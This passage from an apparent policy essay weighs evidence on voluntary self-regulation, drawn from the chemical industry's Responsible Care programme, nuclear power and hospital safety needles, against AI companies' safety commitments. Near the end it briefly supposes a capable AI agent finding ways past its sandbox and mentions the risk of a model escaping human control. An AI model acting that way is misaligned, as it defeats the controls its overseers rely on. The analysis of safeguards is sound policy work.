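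Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to separate the programme's effect from other pressure to clean up, partly by looking at each company's other plants. Suppose local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Dow then has more reason to join Responsible Care, but that pressure shouldn't directly change how much a Dow plant in Louisiana pollutes. If the Louisiana plant gets cleaner anyway, the programme may be the cause. This works only if plants don't share cleaner technology, which is a fairly strong assumption. Using data from 1988 to 2001, they found that members' plants did not on average reduce their pollution intensity compared with similar plants outside the programme, and in some versions of the analysis they increased it.

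The results for accidents were very different. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that taking part prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, but both methods showed that a programme without outside checks or penalties had made plants safer.

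The difference may depend on who is harmed when a company breaks its promise. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and may injure its staff, while toxic emissions mostly harm other people. If that is the explanation, a norm works reasonably well when it helps a company do what is already in its interest. AI companies would then be more likely to keep promises to protect model weights than promises to give up a profitable release.

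Responsible Care began requiring members to get third-party certification in 2005. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no statistically discernible effect of certification on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. Certification might have had an effect too small for these studies to detect, but a large effect would probably have shown up.

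This result is less encouraging than the one from Gujarat, where better auditing reduced pollution. The Gujarat auditors had a legal limit to measure against, but Responsible Care's codes mostly covered management practices, so a company could probably satisfy a certifier without emitting less. Anthropic's promised annual check on whether it followed its own procedures may have the same weakness.

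### How far the chemical evidence applies

Even if the wording of Responsible Care's codes had never been weakened, its members would still have cut their pollution no faster than other companies. A low decay rate in the text of a commitment therefore doesn't show that the commitment changes behavior, since a commitment can last for years because it requires very little.

Responsible Care is most comparable to AI promises that are vague about results and let companies grade themselves. It is less comparable to specific promises, such as publishing a risk report every six months, because its pollution code did not set an output and a date.

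The study by King and Lenox covered around 1,500 chemical companies, so a poor performer could go unnoticed. Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and journalists and watchdogs follow each one closely, so shame may work better on them. But the law required chemical plants to report their emissions every year. AI developers have no equivalent number for the risk that a model will escape human control, so a decline in their performance would be much harder to measure.

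King and Lenox mention that self-regulation seems to have worked in nuclear power. That industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and regulation limited competition between them. The industry's safety institute could also pass a bad assessment to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. Frontier AI also has few companies, but competition between them is not limited in the same way, and no regulator in the United States can yet shut down a model on the same terms.

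### Safer needles and safety training

Hospitals provide a more direct comparison between a technical safeguard and a norm. Nurses and doctors sometimes prick themselves with used needles, which can infect them with a patient's disease. A hospital can train its staff to be careful, or it can buy needles with a safety feature, such as a shield that covers the tip after use.

One hospital trust in Birmingham, England, tried both over four years. According to *Impact of safety needle devices on occupationally acquired needlestick injuries* (2006), staff in four clinical areas reported these numbers of injuries:

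| Year | What the hospital did | Injuries per 100,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Recorded injuries before the changes | 16.9 |
| 2002 | Ran an awareness campaign | 13.9 |
| 2003 | Gave only standard training | 20 |
| 2004 | Introduced three safety devices, with training | 6 |

These results are only weak evidence that a norm decayed once the campaign ended and that a technical fix then worked. The fall in 2002 was so small that it could easily have been chance (p = 0.813), so there may have been no improvement to lose. The fall in 2004 was only just statistically significant (p = 0.045). The study followed the safety devices for only one year, so it can't show that their effect lasted longer than the campaign's. Staff might also have become more or less willing to report injuries from one year to the next.

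*Prevention of needle-stick injuries in healthcare facilities* (2015), a review of 17 studies, gives more reliable estimates of the size of the effects, though not of how long they last. Training alone cut injuries by about a third (a ratio of 0.66, where 1 means no change), safety devices alone by about half (0.51), and the two together by about 62% (0.38).

The devices did better than training, but the margins of error overlap (0.40 to 0.64 for devices and 0.50 to 0.89 for training). Training still helped. If the two measures worked independently, their combined ratio would be 0.66 × 0.51 ≈ 0.34, close to the 0.38 that the studies found. A hospital that bought safer needles and cancelled its training would probably lose part of the benefit.

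Most hospitals choose their own safety measures, so the selection problem arises here too. A Dutch trial avoided it by randomly assigning 23 hospital divisions, with 796 staff, to three groups. One group got safety needles and a workshop, another got only the workshop, and the third got neither. *Interventions to prevent needle stick injuries among health care workers* found that reported injuries fell most in the group that got both. This shows that adding the needles to the workshop helped, but because no group got the needles alone, the trial can't show whether they could replace the workshop.

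Safety needles also depend on people, because some designs require the user to activate the shield. *Causes of Needlestick and Sharps Injuries When Using Devices* concludes that safety devices work only if staff use and dispose of them correctly, and that some injuries may happen because nobody activated the device. In German insurance data for 2015 to 2024, 31.1% of injuries from sharp instruments involved a device with a safety feature, according to *Circumstances of Percutaneous Sharps Injuries in German Healthcare Workers*. That share would be low if safety devices made up most of the devices in use and alarmingly high if they made up a tenth, so it doesn't by itself show that they are useless.

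The same distinction appears across many kinds of workplace. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 100 studies and found that engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when nobody had to decide whether to use them. Efforts to improve safety culture had more modest effects, at least over short periods. Laws and enforcement also helped, and their smaller effects could still add up because they reach so many people. There was too little evidence to judge audits and certification.

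### How far the hospital evidence applies

This research supports automating safeguards against mistakes by ordinary staff and users. An engineer in a hurry is in a similar position to a busy nurse. A system that refuses to release model weights without a second person's approval doesn't depend on either person remembering their training. A filter that checks every request is even better, because nobody has to switch it on each time.

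The comparison with needle shields, which prevent accidents, is weaker when someone is trying to defeat the safeguard. People who want help with a weapon search for ways past a filter, and a capable AI agent may find ways past its sandbox. A control that works well against accidents can therefore become less effective as attackers learn, even if the company doesn't change it.

The hospital comparison is weakest for promises that bind a company's leaders. A nurse usually can't change which needles the hospital buys, but the executives who promise to keep a filter can order engineers to loosen it. A closer comparison would be whether hospital managers keep paying for safety needles when the budget is tight, but none of these studies followed managers long enough to find out.
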